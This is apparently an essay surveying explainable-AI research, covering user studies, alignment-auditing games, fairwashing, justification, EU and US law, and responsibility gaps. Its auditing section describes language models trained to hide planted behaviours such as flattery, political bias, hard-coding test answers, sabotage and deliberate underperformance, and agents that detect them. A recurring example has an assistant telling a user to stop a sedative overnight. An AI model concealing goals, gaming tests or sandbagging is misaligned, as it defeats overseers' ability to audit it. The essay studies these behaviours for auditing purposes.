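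One difficulty is that a heat map can highlight a tag only on an image that has one, so an engineer who happens to inspect x-rays without tags will see nothing wrong. The attribution methods also tended to highlight the tag even when the classifier ignored it, so a highlighted tag might be a false alarm. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on this task, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective at it. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

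An engineer who already suspects the tag can test for it directly. Explanations would be most valuable for leading her to suspect it, but these results are weakest for that use.

### Searching a language model for a planted flaw

Researchers often test tools for language models in an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. Three of four teams discovered this. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Four teams are too few to tell how much interpretability tools helped compared with searching the data.

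Human teams are also hard to reuse, because they remember the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

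| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Many opening words for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Records from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent gets all of the tested model's replies. None of the three uses the tested model's internals. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

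Tools that use the model's activations raised success rates in some settings and lowered them in others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations instead. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points. The best tools in this group were activation oracles and steering along a direction that encourages confessions. Sparse autoencoders added little overall.

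The tools did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which had detected features for AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that generate prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could have good evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its features included one for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. These failures resemble those of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, who also failed to use the evidence they had, the jump at age 38.

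Other auditing results depend heavily on what the model is hiding. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours just by holding hundreds of conversations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Developers have most reason to want tools that examine a model's internals in cases like this.

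Planted flaws may be a poor guide to natural ones, since narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* avoided this problem by studying unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. AI agents had to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

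### From these experiments to developers' work

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what participants had to find. Explanations helped when people could see and name the answer, such as the snow that Ribeiro and colleagues' students spotted, but helped much less when the answer was a subtle difference between two ears or a blur that nobody had thought to look for. The students' task was much easier than the one Adebayo and colleagues set.

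Developers choosing a tool have reason to give little weight to surveys of whether users find it helpful. Karny and colleagues' participants liked the chart, and Hase and Bansal's students gave high ratings to explanations that didn't clearly help them.

Colin and colleagues paid people $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work. A developer has weeks and knows far more about the model, so the study's figures are weak evidence of how much a heat map would help her. The kinds of mistake participants made may generalize better to developers. Professionals in Kaur and colleagues' study also accepted explanations because they looked reasonable or because the tool was popular, although the more experienced ones did so less.

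A bigger difference is that developers can nearly always run the model on the test inputs, which participants in the prediction studies couldn't do. A fair test for developers would compare an hour spent with an explanation to an hour spent trying inputs. *AuditBench* comes closest to this, because its agent could always question the model, and trying more inputs was the best use of extra effort there. For the assistant, trying more inputs would mean generating thousands of messages about different drugs, from cheerful and anxious users, and reading the answers.

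Stronger auditing agents could change that result. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model as their agent, and they suggest that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. A better agent might have understood the clue about programming formats. But the models being audited are also changing, and a tool that works on a 70-billion-parameter model with one planted habit may miss a flaw that emerged gradually in a much larger model.

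Newer prediction studies often replace the human participants with language models, because experiments on people are slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same design as the one being explained, to predict that model's outputs. It then estimates how useful the explanations would be to people from how much they improve the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model predicted answers to altered questions best when the explanation pointed to the most influential sentence, and fluent explanations were not always useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models, so their results can be compared.

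Poché and colleagues found that a language model can ignore explanations and solve the task itself, which makes it a doubtful substitute for a person. A language model is also unlikely to be overloaded by eight coefficients, so an experiment with language models might well have missed the overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in people. These differences matter less if developers leave the auditing to AI agents, because the agents will then read the explanations.

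## From explaining an output to justifying it

A bank that knows why its model refused an applicant still has to decide whether the refusal was right. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason relevant to that question, which are easiest to tell apart when a person makes the decision.

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because he thinks she missed three payments last year. She missed none. The officer had opened another customer's file by mistake. The mix-up is an explanatory reason because it explains why he refused her, even though he didn't know about it. The missed payments are his motivating reason, the consideration he acted on, although they never happened. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against a decision. For example, the applicant's income easily covers the repayments, which is a normative reason to lend to her whether or not the officer thought of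 it.

The applicant's postcode helps explain why the credit model refused her, because it did much to raise her risk score. Baum and colleagues would also call the postcode one of the model's motivating reasons, in the thin sense that the model had this information and the information helped determine the output. They don't suggest that the model was aware of anything. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) treat explanatory and motivating reasons as one kind and doubt that machines have motivations anyone can readily discern.

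Neither label shows whether the postcode helps justify refusing her. Even if people in her district default more often, the bank still needs an argument for counting her neighbours' defaults against her.

### Complete explanations that justify nothing

If the model were fully transparent, the bank's developers could list every weight, training record and calculation step that contributed to this refusal. But they could produce the same kind of list for a refusal that everyone accepts and for one that everyone finds outrageous. Every output has a complete causal history, so having one can't make an output right.

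Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing a queue for donated organs. It weighs all the right factors appropriately, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understands this algorithm has a reason to trust it less. Müller (2025) makes the related point in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why their credit card applications failed want a justification in terms of reasons as well as an account of the causes.

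The sedative answer also has causes. They might include thousands of posts congratulating people who quit smoking overnight, but none of those posts is a reason to stop taking a sedative overnight.

Explanations can still uncover facts that matter to a justification, such as that the bank counted only one of the applicant's two jobs. They are more useful for challenging a decision than for defending it, because one bad reason that made the difference may be enough to discredit a refusal, but a defence has to show that the good reasons were enough to support it.

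### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop trying to extract motivating reasons from opaque models and instead give normative reasons for the models' decisions. They think LIME and SHAP provide neither kind of reason. Both methods approximate the model after the fact, so they don't reveal what produced its decisions, and they don't track moral considerations. If a model is reliable and its decisions are justifiable, people can trust it without an explanation, much as they have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works.

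Their main analogy is with American appeals courts. An appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she still reviews the reasons in his written opinion rather than trying to find out what really motivated him. In the same way, a patient ranked low in an automated queue for kidneys should hear how his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life compare with other patients'.

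This works well for the sedative answer. The danger of seizures is a decisive reason against telling the user to stop tonight. If the assistant had told her to see a doctor and reduce the dose gradually, medical facts would have justified that advice however it was produced. The developers can therefore judge the answer without looking inside the assistant, though they need an explanation to fix the assistant.

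The refused loan is a harder case. A trial judge writes an opinion, but the credit model only outputs a score, so someone at the bank has to supply the reasons afterwards. The bank might say that the applicant's debts are too large for her income, which could be a good reason. But if the model approves people with the same debts and income who live in other postcodes, the bank doesn't treat debts of that size as enough for a refusal, and her postcode made the difference.

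In Babic and colleagues' own examples, too, what caused a decision sometimes matters. They say people may believe that race should never enter into the decision about Tom's place in the queue. Whether it did is partly a question about how the model works. They also accept that an appeals judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

Their position still holds if they amend it slightly. To justify the refusal, the bank has to know how its model treats comparable applicants, but it can usually learn this by running the model on altered applications, without understanding how the model works internally.

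### Reasons that a loan officer can weigh

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who has to act on a system's recommendation often needs a reason explanation, which states the considerations that led the system to its recommendation, how strongly each counted, and whether it counted for or against. These considerations are the system's motivating reasons. They think the explanation should give these rather than normative reasons because the system may be wrong, and the person can discover that only by comparing its reasons with the facts.

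Suppose a loan officer wants to approve an applicant, but the model recommends refusing her. If the model's reasons include a low income, the officer can check the file and find that her second job was left out. Baum and colleagues call this a disagreement of fact. In a disagreement of relation, the officer and the model use the same facts but give them different roles. The model may count a recent house move against her, while the officer knows she moved for a better-paid job and thinks this removes the concern. Once he sees where he and the model differ, he can make a decision and defend it.

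Few existing methods provide this much. Baum and colleagues give the example of a job applicant whose mother bribed Yale to admit her. A counterfactual explanation might be that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The manager can't tell from this whether the system treated the bribe as a mark against her character, as cancelling the value of her degree, or as both. Shapley values have a similar limitation, since they can be identical under the AND and OR lending rules. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that behaves like the original on similar cases and identifying its reasons, but the original may not share them.

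The sedative user makes the final decision herself, with no equivalent of the loan officer between her and the assistant. A reason explanation might list her determination to stop and how well she felt as factors the assistant relied on. A pharmacist would notice that the list omits withdrawal. The user probably wouldn't, because she was asking the assistant what she should consider.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Babic and colleagues focus mostly on what the refused applicant should receive, and Baum and colleagues on what the officer needs to work that out. The positions do conflict when the officer disagrees with the model, because normative reasons alone would not let him tell whether the model's output reflected something he had missed.

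### How short a justifying explanation can be

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks what people need from an explanation to assess whether a decision was justified. He argues that in many cases the explanation only has to be brief enough for a person to grasp and to predict what the system will do with other inputs at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what they will decide in other cases. In those cases, it doesn't have to be complete or describe how the system really works.

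Zerilli favours explanations in the everyday language of beliefs and aims, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends for anything whose behaviour it helps to predict. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that mattered most to its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. Zerilli thinks it would be odd to demand much more of machines that do the same jobs. He adds that such an explanation only purports to justify a decision. Someone who knows about lending or sentencing still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

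LIME's explanation that a classifier called an animal a wolf because of the snow behind it meets this standard. It is short, it lets developers predict further mistakes, and anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that the reason is bad. For the sedative answer, the explanation "The user has decided to stop, and the assistant aims to support her" might also meet it. Even if this describes the assistant only roughly, a reviewer can see from it that the danger played no part in the answer.

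Zerilli allows exceptions, since people may need a deeper explanation when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret. One model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Without knowing this, a reviewer couldn't have told whether advice based on the correlation was sound.

His account is weakest when it matters which of two correlated features a model used. If a model predicted reoffending from age and criminal history, he says, an explanation based on race would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. A defendant would have very different objections to a court using his race and to it using his criminal record, and the court would need a different defence in each case. An explanation can predict the scores accurately without showing which objection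 and defence apply.

Zerilli also observes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. The people who choose the explanations aren't.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could use a brief and fairly accurate explanation to make an unfair model look fair. They imagined a group of people who complain about a model's decisions and demand an explanation. The company answers with a short list of rules that it presents as a summary of the model. (Companies can manipulate attribution scores too, but this trick needs no changes to the model.)

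Their program, LaundryML, adapts the CORELS search for rule lists. It looks for lists that minimise

(1 − β) × share of decisions the list gets wrong + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules

A list's decision counts as wrong when it differs from the model's. The gap is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share that receives a favourable output. Raising β makes the program give more weight to keeping the gap small and less to matching the model. The researchers generated many lists, kept those with at most half the model's gap, and chose the one that matched the model most often.

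| Prediction and groups | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Agreement with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance put sex second for the original income model and last for the rule list. The rule list for reoffending should raise suspicion, since its predictions differ from the model's for one person in four, but the one for income might well satisfy an inspector.

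Justifying outputs to one person at a time was even easier. The test covered 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable output from the income model, in parts of the data where the model treated men and women differently. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same output as the model and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

A rule list can match most of a model's decisions without reproducing a large gap between groups. Suppose the bank's model refuses 200 of 500 applicants born abroad and 100 of 500 others, a gap of 20 percentage points. A rule list that approves 100 of the refused foreign-born applicants, and otherwise copies the model, refuses 100 people in each group. This list has no gap but still agrees with the model on 90% of all cases.

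An inspector could catch this by checking agreement separately for each group, because it is 80% for people born abroad and 100% for the rest. But the bank could choose another list that approves 50 of the foreign-born applicants the model refused and refuses 50 of the other applicants the model approved. Both groups would then have 150 refusals and 90% agreement. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences in agreement between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that nobody can eliminate it completely in general.

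In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on four datasets with several kinds of model. Simple stand-ins with less than half the original model's gap agreed with that model on more than 81% of cases in the reoffending data and more than 90% in the other three datasets. The stand-ins matched the model about as well on people outside the group they were built for, and they also matched other models trained for the same task. An inspector who tests a suspicious explanation on new people may therefore find nothing wrong.

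These rule lists are brief and mostly predict the model's outputs correctly, so they come close to meeting Zerilli's two conditions, but they would lead a reviewer to the wrong verdict. They are also a problem for Babic and colleagues, because a bank can choose a respectable reason, such as "Your income is under £25,000 and you owe more than £5,000", after refusing the loan. Babic and colleagues reply to such worries that a stated reason at least gives people something to scrutinise. The applicant's best response is to ask whether the bank gave loans to anyone else who fits the rule. If it did, the rule was not the bank's policy, and the bank can't use it to justify refusing her.

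### Outputs that someone can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that after-the-fact explanations of single outputs never have ethical value. He divides outputs into those that people can verify independently and those that they can't. If a model labels a mole cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so the patient gains nothing from hearing that the mole had a suspicious edge. He counts the choice of the best job candidate as unverifiable, because even if the person hired does well, someone else might have done better. He thinks people need to evaluate the considerations behind such a choice, but that an explanation method can't be trusted to reveal them because the method is itself opaque.

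He does accept that people can learn from explanations. For example, an unexpected feature in the explanation of a model's output about a mole could give cancer researchers a hypothesis to test.

The biopsy example covers only the moles that the model calls cancerous. If the model calls a mole harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and if the model is wrong, nobody finds out until the cancer spreads. Lending has the same problem. When the bank approves a loan, it eventually finds out whether the borrower repays, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Robbins treats loan refusals as unverifiable, and in practice he is right, though they are unverifiable partly because the bank chose not to lend.

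His strongest argument about such cases concerns proxies. A model might combine an applicant's address, name and other details into a stand-in for race that nobody would recognise in a list of scores, so an explanation that shows no sign of bias can't show that a refusal was fair. Explanations still have obvious ethical value. If one points to place of birth, the developers can test that lead and stop the bank from refusing people on those grounds, even if this would miss a subtler proxy.

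Robbins puts generated text among the unverifiable outputs, but notes that people can and must verify the claims in it. The advice "Stop tonight" depends on the claim that stopping suddenly is safe, which a pharmacist could correct in a minute. Robbins seems right about the sedative user, because having someone check the advice before she follows it would protect her far better than an account of the assistant's activations, although it is difficult to get her to ask.

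### Justifying one output and justifying a release

The bank owes the refused applicant a justification of one output, but its developers also have to justify releasing the model. Justifying one may not justify the other. If a model wrongly refuses fewer people than any alternative, the bank may be right to use it and still have no justification for any of the wrongful refusals. A model that was reckless to release will also refuse some people who can't afford a loan, and those refusals may be justified even though the release wasn't.

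To justify the refusal, the bank needs correct facts about the applicant, a defensible lending standard, and evidence that it applies the standard to people like her. To justify the release, it needs the model's error rates for different groups, the costs of each kind of error, and a comparison with the alternatives, including a readable model and the officers who made the decisions before. It also needs a way to correct mistakes, since a release is easier to defend if refused applicants can appeal. Some philosophers think accuracy alone can justify using a model, but even they would need figures like these to show that the model is accurate.

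The evidence for releasing a model sometimes has to include an explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it is much harder to justify if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The judgment therefore depends on what causes the disparity, although the cause may lie in the measurements rather than in the workings of a model.

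Their paracetamol example also applies here. Clinical trials justify selling the drug, but a doctor who recommends it still has to ask whether this patient has a damaged liver. Similarly, the assistant's developers could test its answers to thousands of realistic questions about medicines and compare them with what users would otherwise find or do. Good results might justify releasing the assistant, but it would still be wrong to tell this user to stop tonight.

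Organisations can't write a justification for every output. Babic and colleagues think nobody needs one for each stock trade an algorithm makes, but that someone denied scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, they suggest that people should be able to ask for a justification, as they can appeal a ruling to a higher court.

### What the law requires

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, and Müller notes that scholars dispute how far its right to an explanation goes. The EU Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.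 Giving them a mathematical formula isn't enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. The words "actually applied" should rule out a fairwashed list of rules, provided someone can detect that it is fairwashed.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers credit scoring, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment has moved the main deadline for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the Act as partly in application, with full effect in 2028. The postponement mainly concerns the duties of those who build and use these systems,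 so a bank would be unwise to assume that it also delays the right in Article 86.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Lenders can't just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the official commentary on the rules doesn't require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it accepts "length of residence" as a reason.

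All these rules concern decisions about a person, so they would do little for the sedative user, who received only advice. They mostly give the refused applicant explanatory reasons. Discrimination law forbids certain grounds for refusing her, but otherwise a lender can send her an accurate notice on time without showing that its reasons were good.

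## Whether explanations make developers responsible

A refusal letter can list accurate reasons without settling who is responsible if the refusal was wrong. Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody can predict or control it well enough. This responsibility gap arises partly from ignorance, so explanation methods might help close it.

*Explanation, Justification, and Responsibility*, an unsigned abstract for a talk at the High-Performance Computing Center in Stuttgart (HLRS), argues that explainable AI methods help to close responsibility gaps insofar as they let people predict, control and justify an AI system's actions. The speaker was very probably Carlos Zednik, whom HLRS lists as a keynote speaker at its 2023 conference on trust and reliability. He had made the same argument in Dresden in November 2022, and appears to have presented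 it only in talks. Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, similarly thinks explanations help people to be responsible by allowing them to justify what they do.

### The argument in steps

A summary of the Dresden talk, TU Dresden's *Workshopbericht „Moral Responsibility and Explainable Artificial Intelligence“* (2022), gives enough detail to set the argument out:

1. A person can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can predict, control and justify it.
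2. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so programmers, engineers and regulators can't do this.
3. Therefore nobody is fully responsible for what such systems do.
4. Explanation methods can help people to predict, control and justify the behaviour of opaque systems.
5. Therefore, to the extent that they do so, they help to make people responsible again.

Zednik's requirement that developers be able to "justify" an output presumably means that they must be able to tell whether it is justified. This fits his example of a lending model, where an explanation might reveal that the model relies on discriminatory factors. If developers were responsible only for outputs they could justify, they would escape responsibility for the worst ones, such as telling the sedative user to stop tonight, because those have no justification.

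Even with that amendment, the argument shows only that explanations can remove an obstacle to responsibility. An explanation can make someone responsible only if they also have the power to act on it. Suppose a university researcher explains the bank's credit model so well that she can predict every refusal and judge whether it is fair. She still isn't responsible for the refusals, because she has no say over the model.

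### Whether existing methods give developers enough

Zednik suggested LIME and counterfactual explanations for prediction, and saliency maps for justification. For control, he suggested surrogate models and methods that find which parts of a network detect particular features. He concluded cautiously that explanation methods make prediction easier, sometimes help with justification, and "sometimes, perhaps" help with control.

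The evidence suggests that some of these pairings overstate what the methods let developers do. LIME's scores are useful only for inputs close to the one explained, and changing a surrogate does not change the original model. A saliency map may look much the same after someone has replaced the network's weights with random numbers. If step 4 is true only to a small extent, so is the conclusion.

A bad explanation can even widen the responsibility gap. Suppose a bank's developers run an attribution method on a model, get a score near zero for place of birth, and reasonably conclude that the model ignores it, when in fact the model discriminates on that basis. Before they ran the method, they knew they couldn't tell whether the model discriminated, so releasing it would have been a risk they chose to take. Now they sincerely believe that it doesn't and have some evidence for that belief, which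 gives them a better excuse for releasing it.

Timing is another difficulty, because an explanation of a refusal comes too late to prevent it. But the model goes on making decisions, and what the developers learn from one refusal applies to similar ones later. Explanations of single outputs can therefore help to close the gap for harms that recur, though not for the first occurrence.

Robbins argued in 2019 that explanations are useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision, and that if they do, they could write an ordinary program using those considerations instead of machine learning. But it is much easier to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones. A developer who learns that place of birth drives loan refusals can tell that something is wrong, even if she couldn't write a formula for credit risk.

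### Koskinen's doubt and Peters's six checks

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen doubts that developers could answer for a system's processing even if an explanation cited only sensible reasons. Her argument concerns science, which she thinks depends on trust between people who can answer for their work. A researcher who sorts data into categories must be able to explain, when asked, what the categories are based on and what criteria were used in a particular case. If an opaque system did the sorting, the researcher can't explain this, and so can't guarantee that the choices involved were morally and socially acceptable. Koskinen thinks explanation methods don't solve this problem.

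Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that human scientists would fail the same test, because irrelevant features can influence their classifications without their noticing. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on a brain scan, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. Peters thinks these are strong reasons to accept her conclusion, even though nobody can inspect how she reached it. Developers of an opaque classifier could in principle offer the same kinds of reasons, using a heat map to point out the relevant features.

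The comparison is weakest on the plaques. Other doctors know what plaques are and why they matter, so they can check the neuroradiologist's reason themselves. A heat map gives them less to check because, as with the two kinds of fox, it doesn't show what the evidence was.

Peters adds that developers don't have to take explanations on trust. He lists six ways of checking them:

- Train different models on the same data and see whether LIME's explanations differ.
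- Compare the features that LIME, SHAP and other methods highlight.
- Mask the highlighted features and see whether the model's performance drops.
- Create cases in which certain features are different and see whether the output changes.
- Add noise to the inputs, or use other subsets of the data, and see whether the explanation stays the same.
- Make small changes to the highlighted features and measure how much the output moves.

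Of these checks, the ones that mask or change features are better, because only they test whether the features affect the output. The others test whether explanations are consistent, but a difference between two models' explanations doesn't show that either explanation is wrong, since models trained on the same data can rely on different features.

With the causal checks, Peters's argument is a good one for small models such as the bank's, which has few inputs to test. Developers can do far less of this checking for an assistant that accepts any text. Peters's view allows for this difference, because he thinks epistemic responsibility (responsibility for whether a result is well founded) comes in degrees that vary with the remaining uncertainty. In both cases, however, the explanation mainly suggests which experiments to run.

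Peters also objects that Koskinen's view would let developers disown their systems by pointing out that the systems are opaque. Koskinen replies that developers are morally responsible, and in some cases legally responsible, for making tools whose workings they can't take epistemic responsibility for. Peters argues that they have epistemic responsibility too, because they choose the training data, the training procedure and the tests. On both views, developers are morally responsible for opaque systems even without an explanation of how those systems work.

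### Explanations that move the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations may draw attention away from developers. People often blame someone for the reasons she acted on, so if a system seems to give reasons for its decisions, they may see it as a suitable target for blame. They may also think it more capable and more deliberate than a system that outputs only a score.

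The blame may also fall on the person the system judged. A counterfactual explanation can suggest to a refused applicant that she could have changed the result, though often she couldn't. She may learn, for example, that she needed more collateral but have no way of getting any. Lima and colleagues fear that companies will exploit both impressions to distance themselves from decisions that their products make.

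The assistant explained that it was supporting the sedative user's decision. This explanation makes the assistant sound like a well-meaning adviser and the user like the person who made the choice. It leaves out the company, which released the assistant without testing its advice on sedatives.

The evidence for such shifts is mostly indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They also cite studies which found that people's apparent reasons and intentions affect how much others blame them. The claim that an explanation would increase the blame on a system is an inference from these findings. To test it directly, researchers could describe the same harmful decision to two groups, give only one group the system's explanation, and ask both who is to blame.

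Even if the inference is right, public opinion doesn't decide who is responsible, and a court could hold the company liable whatever most people think. Lima and colleagues reply that public opinion influences regulation, and that liability rules that clash with it may slow the adoption of useful systems. They recommend readable models over post hoc explanations, and wording that doesn't present a system as an agent. They also want companies to test explanations on the people who will receive them and to record human choices from the start of a project. Because companies benefit from looking less responsible than they are, they favour binding regulation over voluntary measures.

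### The case for reliability without explanations

Some philosophers think that people can properly use an opaque system, even for high-stakes decisions, as long as it is reliable enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, discusses three versions of this view:

- Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in trusting the dose of chemotherapy that a reliable system recommends. They mean more by reliability than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality.
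- Alex London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests.
- Maya Krishnan argues that reliability is enough to justify a belief, and that developers can detect discrimination by looking at how a system's outputs differ between groups.

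If these philosophers are right, closing the responsibility gap doesn't require explanations either. A developer who knows that her credit model wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and which groups they mostly come from, already has much of what she needs to answer for releasing it.

In his reply, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. He points out that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the system's. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate and could change their answers. People with this help were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a control group without it.

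Buijsman's explanation is that when participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. This can't be the whole story. Suppose they started out as accurate as the control group and switched in 28% of disagreements, equally often whether the system was right or wrong. Their accuracy would have risen by

0.28 × (86 − 55.5) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

to about 64%. They must therefore have switched too often when the system was wrong, or have been worse at the task to begin with. In either case, the system's accuracy told its developers very little about how accurate its users would be.

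Other people rely on a system too much. In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose system was 75% accurate. In 2023, BCG consultants who used GPT-4 for a business problem gave answers that were 23% worse than those of colleagues without it. A short training session on using GPT-4 made the drop larger, at 29% compared with 16% for consultants who didn't have the training.

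GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which would probably do much better on the same problem. Buijsman's worry still applies, because the recruiters paid less attention when their system was better. If people respond to today's assistants in the same way, they will miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

These experiments show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because these explanations don't give people real understanding. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check have done better, including in a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues. In another experiment, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations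 relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its answers became less accurate.

A defender of reliability could argue instead for taking the person out of the process, since the system alone would have been right on 86% of the hotel reviews. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, outcomes are no reason to reject it. But he thinks long-term results also depend on finding and correcting mistakes, which is harder if nobody knows the reasoning behind a decision. He also agrees with philosophers who say that people should be able to challenge decisions about themselves even when this wouldn't improve the results.

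### Keeping the opaque system away from the decision

Buijsman proposes requiring explanations of decisions, but not of every system that contributes to them. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines the rest without AI, so a person can explain every rejection. In another example, a system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests when sepsis is suspected. The doctor then bases her diagnosis on the test results, which she understands.

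The bank could copy the insurer by letting its model approve applicants with low risk scores and sending the rest to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. The officer could then explain any refusal. But the model would still determine who gets an instant loan and who has to wait. If it sent most applicants born abroad to the officer, they would be worse off, and the officer wouldn't mention this when explaining her decisions. Knowing that the model hadn't approved these applicants might also make her more suspicious of them. The developers would still be responsible for any such difference in how the model sorts applicants, and would still need to look for it.

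### Kiener's case against the gap

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. He defines responsibility as answerability, which means that others can properly ask someone to give reasons for what she did. Two things are sufficient for it:

- the person caused some harm, and
- she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

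Kiener's main example is a blameless lorry driver who runs over a child. He took every precaution and couldn't have foreseen the accident, but it would still be appalling if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener, building on the work of the philosopher John Gardner, argues that when someone fails to achieve an obligation's aim, the obligation turns into one to do the next best thing. For the driver, this includes telling the parents what happened, what care he took, and that he takes their loss seriously.

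Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes for two reasons. Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither cause would have been enough alone, and neither person was at fault. Kiener holds that both must answer for the crash. Adding testers, designers and regulators who also contributed wouldn't excuse anyone, because each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. At most, a smaller contribution makes the obligation to answer less pressing.

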